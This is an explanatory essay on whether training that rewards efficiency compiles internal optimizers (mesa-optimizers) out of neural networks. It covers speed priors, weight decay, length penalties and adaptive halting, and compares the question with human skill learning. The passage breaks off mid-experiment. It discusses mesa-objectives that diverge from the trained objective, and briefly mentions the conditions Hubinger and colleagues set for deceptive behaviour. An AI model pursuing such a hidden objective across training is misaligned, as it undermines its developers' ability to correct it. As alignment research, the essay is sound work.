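# Does efficiency pressure in training remove internal optimizers from AI systems?

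## What an internal optimizer is, and what it would mean to compile one away

An internal optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained machine-learning model that itself runs a search. For each input, it looks through possible outputs or plans for one that scores well on an objective represented inside the model. Not every trained model works this way. A neural network consists of many simple calculations controlled by adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on a measure that programmers chose. Training does not specify how the finished network arrives at its outputs, so the network may search, or it may apply specialised rules already learned in training.

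The difference matters to AI safety researchers because a network that searches has its own objective, which may not match the one it was trained on. One argument is that this problem will tend to go away by itself. Searching takes more computation on each run than following ready-made rules, so training that rewards efficiency should turn search into rules, much as a learner driver's deliberate steps become automatic with practice. Training would then "compile away" the internal optimizer. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what counts as search and what happens to it during training.

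### Base optimizers, mesa-optimizers and heuristics

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for elements that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Training fits this definition because gradient descent, the usual method, searches through possible settings of the network's weights by moving them step by step in whichever direction improves the score. Hubinger and colleagues call this process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the trained network also runs such a search, it is a mesa-optimizer (they give *mesa* as Greek for "below", the opposite of *meta*), and the criterion it applies to its own candidates is the mesa-objective.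 Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training.

The definition concerns internal structure, not behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. The mesa-optimizer is the network itself, considered as an algorithm, rather than a small agent somewhere inside it. A network in which training happened to find a search is also a different case from a game-playing program whose developers wrote one by hand, as in the leading Go and chess systems of the time.

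The alternative to search is a heuristic, a learned rule that maps a kind of input to an answer without comparing options. A player can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following simple rules, such as "complete your own row if you can, otherwise block your opponent's", without thinking through the rest of the game. A base optimizer therefore doesn't have to produce a mesa-optimizer for tic-tac-toe.

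Mazes show the contrast better. Suppose the task is to output a path from the entrance to the exit. One program stores a list of turns that solves only one maze. Another keeps a set of partial paths, scores each by how near it comes to the exit, extends the most promising, drops those that hit dead ends, and stops when one reaches the exit. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to illustrate description length, which is the length of the shortest program that specifies an algorithm, regardless of how long it takes to run. For a long and complicated maze, the list of turns takes more space to write down than the general procedure. A base optimizer that favours short programs might therefore produce a program that solves any maze, even if its training contained only one. But the shorter program is slower, because it has to work out at run time the path that the list already contains.

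### Why the line is a continuum

Many systems fall somewhere between those two maze programs. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, divides optimization into two clusters. A selection process constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. Bad early candidates only waste time, because only the final output counts. A control process gets a single run, so every correction matters. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows one path and uses its sensors to steer along the way. The 2019 definition of an optimizer covers selection and leaves out control, a choice that Demski thinks is not obviously right. A guided missile may hold a simple model of where its target is and steer by explicit formulae. It then has something much like a goal, but it would not count as an optimizer because it doesn't compare options.

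The clusters also nest inside each other. A chess program is a controller, since every move in a real game is final, but it chooses each move by selection, examining many before it plays one. A good search algorithm in turn contains a controller, because each choice of which candidate to evaluate next uses processing time that it cannot get back. Demski suggests that the distinction may be more between kinds of analysis than between kinds of object, and admits to still being somewhat confused about it.

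Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes two kinds of optimization by when the work happens. Given a problem x, direct optimization searches for the solution y that maximises a score U(x, y), and it repeats this search for every new problem. Amortised optimization uses a set of solved problems (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on to find, once, the weights φ that minimise the total error of a function f(x; φ) across the set. It then answers new problems by evaluating f, without searching over y.

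The name "amortised" comes from spreading a large initial computation over many later uses. If training takes T units of computation, a direct solution takes d, and one evaluation of f takes a smaller amount a, then amortising saves computation overall once the number of problems exceeds T/(d − a). However, far from its training data, an amortised optimizer is only as good as the generalisation of the function it learned, whereas a direct optimizer can keep computing. Many systems combine the two. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned functions suggest promising moves and estimate the value of positions, and a planner uses both to guide its search.

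A more basic dispute is over what "search" means. Vendrov (2022) argues in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that search takes too much computation for training to favour it, and defines search as a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one. The more candidates a process evaluates, the more search-like it is. A*, a route-finding algorithm that extends the most promising partial route first, is a central example, and a thermostat is a central counterexample. On this scale, a person working on a hard problem doesn't search much, because they weigh perhaps a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstraction and analogy.

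Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition doesn't specify how the process finds the plan. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store may reason that shops are plentiful and free time is scarce, so they pick the time first and then take whichever shop is nearby. Wentworth counts this as search even though the person never compares complete plans.

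Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed about whether Gauss–Jordan elimination counts as search. This textbook method solves a set of linear equations by combining rows, and it computes the answer without evaluating any possibilities. Vendrov found it strange to call this search and objected that Wentworth's definition includes it. Wentworth replied that the definition excludes methods that suit only a small number of problems. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, had a similar worry about matrix inversion and would reserve the word "search" for algorithms that evaluate proposals.

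The same network can meet one definition and fail the other. Evidence that a network has stopped comparing candidates would answer Vendrov's question but not Wentworth's. The definition of a mesa-optimizer fits the narrower sense more naturally, since it describes searching a space for high-scoring elements. Testing for Wentworth's broader capacity requires giving the network a new goal and checking whether it still produces good plans.

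### Compiling, and three things that could happen to a maze solver

A compiler translates a program once so that it runs faster every time afterwards. Training would play the same role for a neural network. Hubinger and colleagues describe two levels at which optimization can happen. The base optimizer can do the work of selecting a finely tuned network, or the network can do the work of selecting finely tuned actions. They suggest that penalizing run-time computation, the work a trained model does to answer one input, shifts optimization towards the base optimizer, which then pre-computes heuristics and stores them in the weights.

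Training can compile away an internal optimizer only if the network first had one. Finding many networks that learned heuristics from the start would therefore not show that training removes internal optimizers once they have formed.

Suppose a network solves mazes by extending and scoring partial paths, and its programmers keep training it while penalizing every step of computation. Over time, the network uses less computation. At least three different explanations for this decrease fit the phrase "compiled away".

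One is replacement, in which the search machinery is gone. If the training mazes come from a dozen fixed layouts, the network can learn to map each layout to a stored list of turns, and gradient descent can repurpose the weights that used to extend paths. This network will fail on any new layout, however long it runs.

Another possibility is bypass, in which the network uses stored lists for the dozen familiar layouts but still runs the path search on unfamiliar ones. Its answers on the training mazes would not distinguish it from the network above.

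Under streamlining, the network still compares paths on every maze but uses less computation. It may have a better estimate of the distance to the exit, or a way of ruling out dead ends early, and so extend thirty paths instead of three hundred. Hubinger and colleagues describe a related case, in which training pre-computes part of the objective. Evolution gave humans a direct concern with finding food and avoiding pain, goals that are easy to pursue and were correlated well enough with reproduction. A child without that shortcut would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of having offspring twenty years later. Proxies of this kind free computation for better planning. A penalty on running time can therefore leave a search in place but change its objective.

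To tell the three apart, an experimenter needs new mazes and some way of disabling the parts of the network that carry the search.

| | Familiar maze, search parts disabled | New maze, network intact | New maze, search parts disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | No such parts to disable; solves it | Fails | Fails |
| Bypass | Solves it | Solves it | Fails |
| Streamlining | Fails | Solves it | Fails |

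Real results will be harder to interpret. Success on a new maze does not prove that the network searched, because some heuristics generalise very well. For example, keeping one hand on the wall will get a walker out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary. Timing is also of limited use, because many networks perform the same sequence of calculations on every input, easy or hard. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some feature off the network's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. *Searching for Search* (2022) warns that probes find correlations. A probe that seems to detect "king safety" in a chess network may really be detecting the number of pieces on the board, and even a feature that is present may play no part in choosing the move. Testing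 whether the network uses a feature requires an intervention, such as changing the internal score of one candidate path and checking whether the output switches to another. Interventions can also mislead, because features are entangled and an edit may disrupt more than its target.

Replacement is the hardest of the three to establish because it is a claim that something is absent. An experimenter who finds no candidate paths may have looked for them in the wrong format. A learned search might also work on constraints or subproblems without ever representing a whole path.

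### In-context and in-weights learning

Much of the experimental evidence on whether training compiles things away concerns learning from examples, where a model can similarly either work out an answer at run time or use a stored one. In-context learning is working out a task from examples in the input while the weights stay unchanged. For example, a language model given several invented words, each paired with a category, may categorise the next one correctly although no such words appeared in its training. In-weights learning is answering from associations that training has stored in the weights, as when a model names the capital of France. To see which kind a model is using, an experimenter can put examples in the prompt that contradict the stored associations and check whether the answer matches the examples or the associations.

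*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) connects in-context learning to earlier research on memory-based meta-learning, in which an inner learning process happens only in a network's memory or activations. This is one optimizer inside another in a weak sense, because the network does input-specific work at run time to fit the examples. It may or may not compare candidate rules in the process. Language models can learn to fit linear regressions from examples in the prompt, which Millidge takes as a sign that they may run an iterative algorithm like gradient descent internally. The post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* examines a stronger claim, that GPT models perform gradient descent on their own activations, one update per layer, and finds the two papers it reviews disappointing. Regression can also be solved directly, by a method such as Gauss–Jordan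 elimination, so correct answers don't show that a model is using an iterative algorithm. A model may also just identify which of many tasks already stored in its weights the examples belong to.

An experiment in which in-weights learning replaces in-context learning is therefore evidence about whether training can move run-time work into the weights. It is much less direct evidence about search for plans.

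Millidge distinguishes optimizers that would operate within a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network's layers) from those that would form across several. A single pass has little room for repeated steps because the number of layers is fixed. But a language model feeds each word it writes back in as input, so its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer) can carry a search much further than one pass allows.

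### What "persistent" adds

A network is a persistent internal optimizer only if it uses the same objective and the same search procedure across different inputs, and both survive further training. Finding one episode of search is therefore not enough. A solver that looks for a short route to the exit in every maze meets the first condition. An in-context learner may use the same procedure on every prompt, but it does not keep its task from one prompt to the next.

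Whether the search persists through further training depends on the kind of maze solver. Under replacement, no search remains to persist. Under streamlining, the search procedure survives, though its objective may change. The outcome is less clear under bypass, where the training mazes never trigger the search. Gradient descent changes weights according to their effect on the training score, so that score doesn't correct an unused search. The search might stay in the weights more or less intact, fade under the penalties on large weights that many training runs include, or be lost as training reuses its weights for something else.

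Persistence in this sense is weaker than a condition that Hubinger and colleagues set for deceptive behaviour, which is that the optimizer's objective "extends across parameter updates". Such an objective covers what happens after training next adjusts the weights, including the results of what they call "successor agents". A maze solver could keep the objective of reaching the exit through a million updates even if that objective always concerned only the maze it was currently solving.

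## The argument from efficiency, and what training actually charges for

The argument that training compiles internal optimizers away has four premises.

1. Training makes run-time computation costly.
2. On the training tasks, heuristics do as well as the optimizer and cost less to run.
3. Gradient descent can find those heuristics.
4. Once heuristics carry the load, the optimizer's machinery fades.

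The first three premises lead only to bypass, because nothing in them removes the search machinery. Replacement needs the fourth as well.

The first premise matters most when the optimizer already performs well. Suppose a network finds the way out of every training maze by searching. Its score is already perfect, so stored lists of turns can't raise it. Nothing pushes the network towards the lists unless training penalizes the search itself. If the search made mistakes, a heuristic could win on accuracy alone. But the argument from efficiency is about the resources a search uses, so it depends on which resources training penalizes.

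### Where the argument comes from

The efficiency argument comes partly from a 2019 hypothesis that a penalty on running time leads the base optimizer to pre-compute heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, counting one bit each time an optimizer halves the set of remaining candidates. They suppose that a given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits, which either the base optimizer or the trained network can supply. For many models at the time, developers used far more computation for training than for running the trained model, so it seemed generally better for training to do the optimization and produce a network of tuned heuristics.

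Under the same hypothesis, a penalty on description length should have the opposite effect and favour mesa-optimizers, for the same reason that a general maze-solving program can be shorter than a list of turns. Hubinger and colleagues offer both predictions as theory, without an experiment. They also make a speculative conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

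If real training favours both short programs and fast ones, the two preferences conflict. Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that the preference for short programs is weak in practice. Vendrov says human programmers look for the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, because their own time costs more than the computer's. With no limit on computation, the shortest program is usually some kind of search. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order.

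Gradient descent instead works within a fixed budget of computation and memory. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training looks for the weights that give the best approximate answers within that budget. Operations used to propose and score candidates could have gone toward a better direct policy. This argument works without a penalty on running time, as long as the budget is tight enough for search to crowd out something more useful. Vendrov doesn't measure how tight real budgets are, and a network with spare capacity might run a small search with almost no loss in performance.

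Vendrov also limits the argument to search in the narrow sense of evaluating candidates, so gradient descent might still select for control, or for internal representations of desired outcomes. Vendrov adds that training may favour search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes, where searching carries little or no penalty. A bias towards simplicity could then lead training to select search.

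The remaining caveat is that human brains, the standard example of an optimizer produced by another optimizer, evolved under a constraint that gradient descent lacks. Evolution had to specify the brain through a genome much too small to list its connections, and this "genomic bottleneck" favours compact designs. Gradient descent has no equivalent because it sets each weight directly. Vendrov allows that future training methods might have one, for example if they spread training over many machines with limited bandwidth between them.

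A commenter on the post instead expected training to produce a network that learns many heuristics and uses them to search more efficiently. Vendrov agreed that networks may already be learning something like this, but would not call the result very search-like if the search did only a tiny part of the optimizing. The commenter is predicting that training would streamline search, which could happen even if training penalized computation.

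### How a preference for speed trades against length

Computer scientists have formalized the preference for fast programs. A prior assigns weights to hypotheses before any data arrive. Ray Solomonoff's classic prior gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), however long the program takes to run. Schmidhuber (2002) points out in *The Speed Prior* that this assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. The speed prior is instead based on the postulate that the total probability of everything no program can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t, as Schmidhuber (2003) explains in *The New AI*.

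Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant with a simple trade-off. If a program p has length |p| in bits and takes t steps, its cost is

|p| + log₂ t

and its weight is 2^(−|p|)/t. One extra bit of length halves the weight, and so does doubling the running time. In Schmidhuber's original version, up to a constant factor, the weight is 2^(−2|p|)/t, so one bit of length counts as much as a fourfold increase in time.

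Suppose a search program takes 2,000 bits to write down and about a million steps (2²⁰) to solve a maze. The alternative, a lookup table, needs 300 bits of code, plus 100 bits for each maze it covers: 20 to recognise the maze and 80 to record a left or right turn at each of 80 junctions. Looking up an answer and printing it takes 128 steps (2⁷). These figures are invented to show how the formula behaves.

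| Program | Length in bits | Steps per maze | Length + log₂ time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search program, any maze | 2,000 | 1,048,576 | 2,020 |
| Lookup table, 12 mazes | 1,500 | 128 | 1,507 |
| Lookup table, 100 mazes | 10,300 | 128 | 10,307 |

The table scores better for a dozen mazes and much worse for a hundred, with the break-even point at about 17. That point would still be about 17 if time were ignored. The table is 8,192 times faster, but the logarithm turns that advantage into only 13 bits, about an eighth of the bits needed to store one more maze.

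A penalty proportional to time has a much larger effect. If every hundred steps added as much to the penalty as one bit of length, the search program's total would be about 12,500, and the table's would be lower for up to about 120 mazes. A heavier time penalty would raise that limit. Whether a preference for speed removes search therefore depends on how heavily time is weighted relative to length.

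In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger weighs up speed priors as a tool for AI safety. A strong enough preference for speed produces a lookup table that memorises everything, so a useful prior also needs a substantial preference for simplicity, and nobody knows the right balance. Counting the logic gates in a circuit avoids having to choose how to weigh the two, since the number of gates reflects both the amount of computation and the length of the description. But it is unclear whether the resulting balance is a good one.

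The post also gives an example in which speed and generality conflict without any table. A program must simulate spheres bouncing around in a box, and in the training data most spheres collide only with their close neighbours. The short program checks every pair for collisions, while the fast one checks only neighbours and fails once the spheres start to mix. Hubinger replies, in defence of speed priors, that training data with enough mixing would correct the mistake.

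None of this is a training method that anyone could run as it stands. Filan and colleagues prove that predictions from their prior make only a logarithmic number of errors on a deterministic sequence that some program computes in polynomial time. But computing the prior takes doubly exponential time. For a real network, the question is which of these penalties gradient descent approximates, if any.

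### One pass costs the same whatever it computes

"Computation" can refer to several quantities, and training treats them differently.

| Cost | What it counts | Whether ordinary training charges for it |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | Bits in the shortest program for the algorithm | Disputed; at most indirectly |
| Weight norm | Overall size of the weights | Yes, in runs that use weight decay |
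| Circuit size | All the operations in one pass | No; programmers set a ceiling |
| Circuit depth | Longest chain of operations that must happen in sequence | No; programmers set a ceiling |
| Average time | Steps per input, averaged over the training inputs | Only if the number of steps can vary and carries a penalty |
| Worst-case time | Steps on the slowest input | Usually as a cap |
| Generated tokens | Words and pieces of words that a language model writes | In some reinforcement learning |

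An ordinary forward pass runs the input through every layer, and each layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights. The multiplication takes as long when a weight is close to zero as when it is large. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two large language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives typical figures. The smaller model has 43 layers and uses 13 billion of its 284 billion weights for each token, and the larger has 61 layers and uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion. Both models contain many alternative blocks of weights called experts, and they run the same number of experts for every token, though which ones run varies. Longer texts take more computation, but the extra amount doesn't depend on which algorithm the weights carry out.

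A network of this kind therefore gains no speed by replacing a search with a stored answer. The architecture does, however, limit how many steps can run in sequence. If a search needs 70 sequential rounds and each takes at least one layer, a 61-layer network can't finish it in one pass. A ten-round search fits and takes no extra time, but it uses room in ten layers that could have held something else, which is the drawback Vendrov has in mind. Hubinger and colleagues describe the limit on sequential steps as an "implicit penalty on time complexity", and they note that a network partly escapes it if it can store and recall intermediate results. A language model does this whenever it writes out a chain of thought.

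Loops also take more parameters to represent in a layered network. A conventional program that repeats a search step ten times needs only one copy of the instructions. A standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has different weights in each layer, so training has to produce the same operation ten times. Search therefore loses much of its advantage in description length.

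A limit on size has a different effect from a limit on depth. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a limited number of weights restricts how complicated a function the network can represent, so training for performance should make the most of those weights. This favours compressed policies, which may include search. A shallow, wide network has room for many stored answers but few layers for repeated steps, while a deep, narrow one has the reverse. Shrinking a network could therefore push it towards or away from search, depending on whether it loses width or depth.

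Opinions differ on whether gradient descent also favours short descriptions when there is plenty of room. Hubinger and colleagues expect almost every base optimizer to have some bias towards simplicity, partly because neural networks tend to fit simple functions to data even without a penalty on their weights. A commenter on Vendrov's post argued that behaviours with short descriptions correspond to a larger share of the possible weight settings, so training is more likely to find them. Vendrov replied that gradient descent finds functions with a low norm, a mathematical measure of size, which is not the same as having a short description. For example, a model consisting of one large grid of numbers generally has no description shorter than the grid itself. Neither side had measured the effect on search.

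The clearest efficiency pressure in ordinary training is on weight norm. According to Vendrov, gradient descent holds time and memory fixed while selecting for a low L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Many training runs do this through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the gradient from the training data offsets this. Weight decay doesn't penalize running time, and there is no obvious reason why a search should need larger weights than a collection of heuristics.

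Weight decay does bear on premise 4, because it gives unused machinery a way to fade. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model was trained with a weight decay of 0.1 and, for most of its initial training, a learning rate of 0.00027. The product of the two is the fraction that a weight loses at each step if nothing else acts on it, so such a weight would halve about every 26,000 steps, in a run of more than 400,000. Search machinery that went completely unused could therefore fade during a long run. But the training text is so varied that general machinery would probably be of some use. Decay is also slower at lower learning rates. At a hundredth of that rate, each halving would take about 2.6 million steps, so a model could stop using a search during a brief later stage of training and still keep the machinery for it nearly intact.

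### Double descent, and depth as a measure of speed

Even if developers could penalise slowness, they might not want to penalise it much. *Musings on the Speed Prior* presents an objection based on double descent, a pattern seen when researchers train larger and larger models on the same data. Performance on new examples first improves with size, then falls to its worst at about the size where a model can first fit every training example, and then improves again. Larger models take more computation to run, so Hubinger treats size as a reasonable stand-in for slowness. The fastest model that fits the data is then the smallest one that does, which is also the one that generalises worst.

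The post replies that depth is a better measure of speed than size. A computer can carry out the operations within a layer at the same time, but it has to finish one layer before starting the next. Research on scaling has found that models with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, which suggests that training could penalise depth heavily without losing much performance. A commenter went further and said that the objection gets double descent wrong. The double descent experiments vary the width of the network, and networks of equal depth run at about the same speed.

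This reply seems right about waiting time, although a developer who pays for electricity and chips still cares about the total number of operations. Hubinger also concedes that relying on depth means giving up on speed priors based on circuit size and average time, half of the available versions. The remaining versions resemble the limit on computation that networks already have.

The objection may also apply less to large language models than to the models in the experiments behind it. Double descent is about models that fit their training data exactly. DeepSeek trained the smaller V4 model on 32 trillion tokens, more than a hundred for each of its weights, so it probably came nowhere near fitting them exactly. Double descent therefore gives us reason to doubt that strong selection for small networks is always harmless, but it is weak evidence that efficiency pressure must fail.

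The claim that extreme speed leads to lookup tables holds for a conventional program that can jump straight to the right entry. But as another commenter on the post pointed out, a circuit needs a depth that grows with the logarithm of n to select one of n entries. For example, a circuit can tell whether a number is odd by reading only the last digit of its binary form, so the depth stays small however long the number is. A table of all the answers would be slower. Hubinger answered that realistic tasks are rarely so easy. Still, the fastest heuristic for a task may be a general rule, in which case penalising computation time would not harm generalisation.

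### Where training does charge by the step

A language model that reasons in writing runs one full pass for every token, so its total computation can vary from one question to the next. Developers can then charge for it. They often don't, according to *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), which notes that standard reinforcement learning gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model used 50 tokens or 2,000. (Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs.)

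The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) maximises the expected value of R − β|τ|, where R is the reward for the answer, |τ| is the number of tokens and β is the penalty per token. Because this is an expected value, training penalises average length, and a model can still use many tokens on a rare hard problem if it uses fewer elsewhere. A common variant penalises length only when the answer is correct. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a reward of 1 − γ|o| for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, where |o| is the number of tokens and γ is small enough to keep length from dominating the reward.

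When training penalizes tokens, premise 2 no longer requires heuristics to match the optimizer's accuracy. They can be somewhat less accurate, by an amount that depends on the size of the penalty, γ. Suppose γ = 0.0001 and a model gets 95% of answers right by reasoning for 2,000 tokens. Each correct answer earns 0.8, so the average reward is 0.76. A shortcut that takes 50 tokens earns 0.995 when it is right, so its average reward is higher once its accuracy passes about 76%. If γ were ten times smaller, the shortcut would need about 93% accuracy.

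Many recent methods vary the penalty with the difficulty of the problem. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes penalties that are larger for easy prompts and smaller for hard ones. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a scheme that had a similar effect by accident. The specialist models produced a group of answers to each problem. A correct answer scored 1 if its length was at or below the median for correct answers and 0.5 if it was longer, while a wrong answer scored 0. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

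If 8 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.375, and long correct answers still score above it. If 12 are correct, the average rises to 0.5625 and training discourages long correct answers. This happens once more than two thirds of the answers are correct. Such penalties therefore fall mostly on problems the model already handles well and barely affect long computation on hard problems. They are better suited to producing bypass than replacement.

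Other developers cap output length, which limits worst-case time. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on another large language model, describes reinforcement learning with a maximum output of 64,000 tokens. The cap itself does not penalize length in answers below the limit. Earlier work had recommended starting with shorter caps and raising them in stages, but the GLM-4.5 developers found that this caused a drop in performance that later training could not fully reverse. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes ThinkPrune, a method that instead lowers the cap as training proceeds.

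*DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate specialist models for three levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty and maximum context. The initial training on 32 trillion tokens had no length penalty, so any general mechanisms the model learned then were already in place when the penalties began.

All of these methods penalize tokens but not the computation inside each forward pass. They therefore reward a model for moving work from its written reasoning into its layers, as well as for doing less work. Experiments are needed to find out how length penalties affect a model's reasoning, but a shorter chain of thought doesn't by itself show that the model has stopped running a search.

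Training can also penalize computation inside the network if the number of internal steps varies. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly, and a halting unit estimates after each loop whether to stop. The idea comes from Adaptive Computation Time, which Alex Graves introduced in 2016. As *When Does Adaptive Halting Win* (2026) describes it, the network stops once its accumulated probability of halting is close to 1, and training adds a "ponder cost" for continuing. This is very nearly the penalty that premise 1 assumes. PonderNet (2021) replaced the ponder cost with a geometric prior, under which each additional loop is less likely than the one before by a constant factor.

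Not all newer versions penalise computation time. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes the usual training objective, which weights the prediction error at each depth by the probability of stopping there and pulls the stopping probabilities towards a target distribution with strength β. This penalises long computation if the target favours early stopping, but there is little or no penalty if the target is even across depths. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that PonderNet's prior is partly meant to keep the network exploring different depths, and its own method rewards the halting unit only for low error on the task.

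The language model AdaPonderLM (2026) has an explicit ponder penalty. The developers of Ouro (2025) train its exit gate with the rest of the model, then refine the gate according to how much another loop improves the prediction. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win* adds a stopping rule to a finished model without changing the weights, which saves computation for users but can't replace search with learned shortcuts. Looped models also reuse their weights, so they need only one copy of a repeated search step. The design that lets training penalize each step therefore restores some of the compactness that search loses in a standard transformer.

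Distillation is the third method that could apply efficiency pressure. It trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. A smaller student has less computation available for each token, but distillation doesn't penalize the computation it uses within that limit. The student can still write at length if its teacher does. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this use of distillation in Alibaba's Qwen3 models (2025). The smaller models generate text, and training brings their probabilities for each token closer to those of larger Qwen models.

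Distillation doesn't always involve a smaller student, however. *GLM-5* (2026) reports using saved versions of the model from earlier training stages as teachers, to recover skills that later stages had weakened. If this has any effect on older internal mechanisms, it preserves them. DeepSeek used distillation to combine its specialists into one model, in place of a final round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. The combined model learns to imitate teachers that were trained under length penalties, so any pressure towards shorter reasoning at that stage comes indirectly, through those teachers.

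## What practised human skills do and do not show

The efficiency argument is appealing partly because it fits everyday experience. People do a new task slowly and with full attention, and after enough practice they do it quickly while thinking about something else. If training changes networks the same way, a network that starts by searching should end up with the equivalent of habits. But psychologists disagree about what practice changes, and a person can get much faster while keeping the slow method intact.

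### Three accounts of what practice does

Suppose a beginner in school algebra has to find two whole numbers whose product is 24 and whose sum is 10. They list the pairs that multiply to 24 and add up each one: 1 and 24 make 25, 2 and 12 make 14, 3 and 8 make 11, and 4 and 6 make 10. This is a small search even in the narrow sense, because it involves checking candidates against a goal. After a few weeks of such puzzles, the student finds the answer much faster.

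In the early 1980s the psychologist John Anderson explained this kind of change as knowledge compilation. At first, a student remembers the method as a set of instructions and uses general-purpose rules to carry them out one at a time. Practice turns the instructions into if–then rules for the particular task, and merges rules that regularly follow one another. The student stops thinking "now add the pair, now compare it with the target" and does both in one step. Carlson, Sullivan and Schneider (1989) describe working memory in models of this type as a mental workspace that forces steps into sequence, so having fewer steps pass through it saves time.

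Compiled rules still work on new numbers. Asked for two numbers with a product of 36 and a sum of 15, the student quickly runs through the factor pairs and finds 3 and 12. Practice has made this search more efficient and let the student bypass the general mechanisms for following instructions, which remain available for the next unfamiliar task.

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) offers the simpler explanation that people remember the answers. Each time a person attends to a problem, they store a separate memory of it, and attending to the same problem again retrieves those memories. The person then uses whichever produces an answer first, retrieval or the original method. In Logan's example, children first add single digits by counting, which is slow but reliable, and later recall the sums they have met many times.

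On this account, practice leads to bypass. A student who has often seen 24 and 10 recalls 4 and 6 before getting to the end of the list. The first time the student sees 36 and 15, there is no answer to recall, so practice on other numbers helps little. Logan allows that people may eventually abandon the original method for familiar problems, but points out that adults can still add by counting.

The race also explains how improvement slows down. In nearly every skill that psychologists have measured, from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems, the time taken follows a power function:

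RT = a + bN^(−c)

Here N is the number of practice trials, a is the fastest possible time, b is the time that practice can save, and c is the rate of learning. With invented values of a = 0.5 seconds, b = 4 seconds and c = 0.5, the first attempt takes 4.5 seconds, the sixteenth 1.5 and the hundredth 0.9. Each encounter adds another record to the race, so the fastest record tends to arrive sooner, but by a smaller margin each time.

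Psychologists expect any serious theory of skill to predict this curve, so a speed-up alone doesn't show which account is right. Performance on new items is a better test, because the gains should carry over to them if practice improves the procedure but not if it stores answers. Logan cites many experiments in which practice helped only with the items and rules that people had practised.

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom built the Soar architecture in the 1980s as a general model of thinking. Soar acts on stored if–then rules as long as they determine what to do next. When they don't, it reaches an impasse, creates a subgoal of resolving it, and searches through possible steps. If the search succeeds, a learning mechanism called chunking writes a new rule that links the relevant features of the situation to the result.

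If Soar had solved the algebra puzzle once, it would have a rule that gives 4 and 6 for a product of 24 and a sum of 10, and it would not reach that impasse again. It might also have a rule for an intermediate result, such as the list of pairs that multiply to 24, which would shorten the search for a product of 24 and a sum of 14. With a product of 36 and a sum of 15, it would reach a new impasse and search as before. Chunking therefore produces bypass on familiar problems and some streamlining on related ones, but the searcher remains.

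None of these accounts implies that the practised skill replaces the original method. A student who gives up algebra may forget how to list the pairs, but that would come from not using the method. Practice on familiar puzzles can at most encourage that disuse. A failure to plan also doesn't show that the ability to plan is gone. Logan describes a driver so deep in conversation with a visitor that they arrive at the office instead of the restaurant. The driver has followed a stored route, but can still plan a route to the restaurant. Likewise, a practised network that fails to plan on some occasion may have a planner that the occasion didn't trigger.

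### When practice improves planning

Experiments on planning are harder to reconcile with the analogy. Psychologists distinguish model-based choice, which uses knowledge of how a task works to predict the result of each option, from model-free choice, which repeats whatever has been rewarded before. Model-free choice takes little computation because it only looks up a value learned from past rewards. If practice replaced planning with learned responses, people's choices should become more model-free as they practise.

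Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, tested how practice affects this balance. Participants chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its own second pair of pictures 70% of the time and to the other picture's pair 30% of the time. Participants then chose a picture from the pair they reached and won either a coin or nothing. The chances of winning drifted throughout, so no choice stayed best for long.

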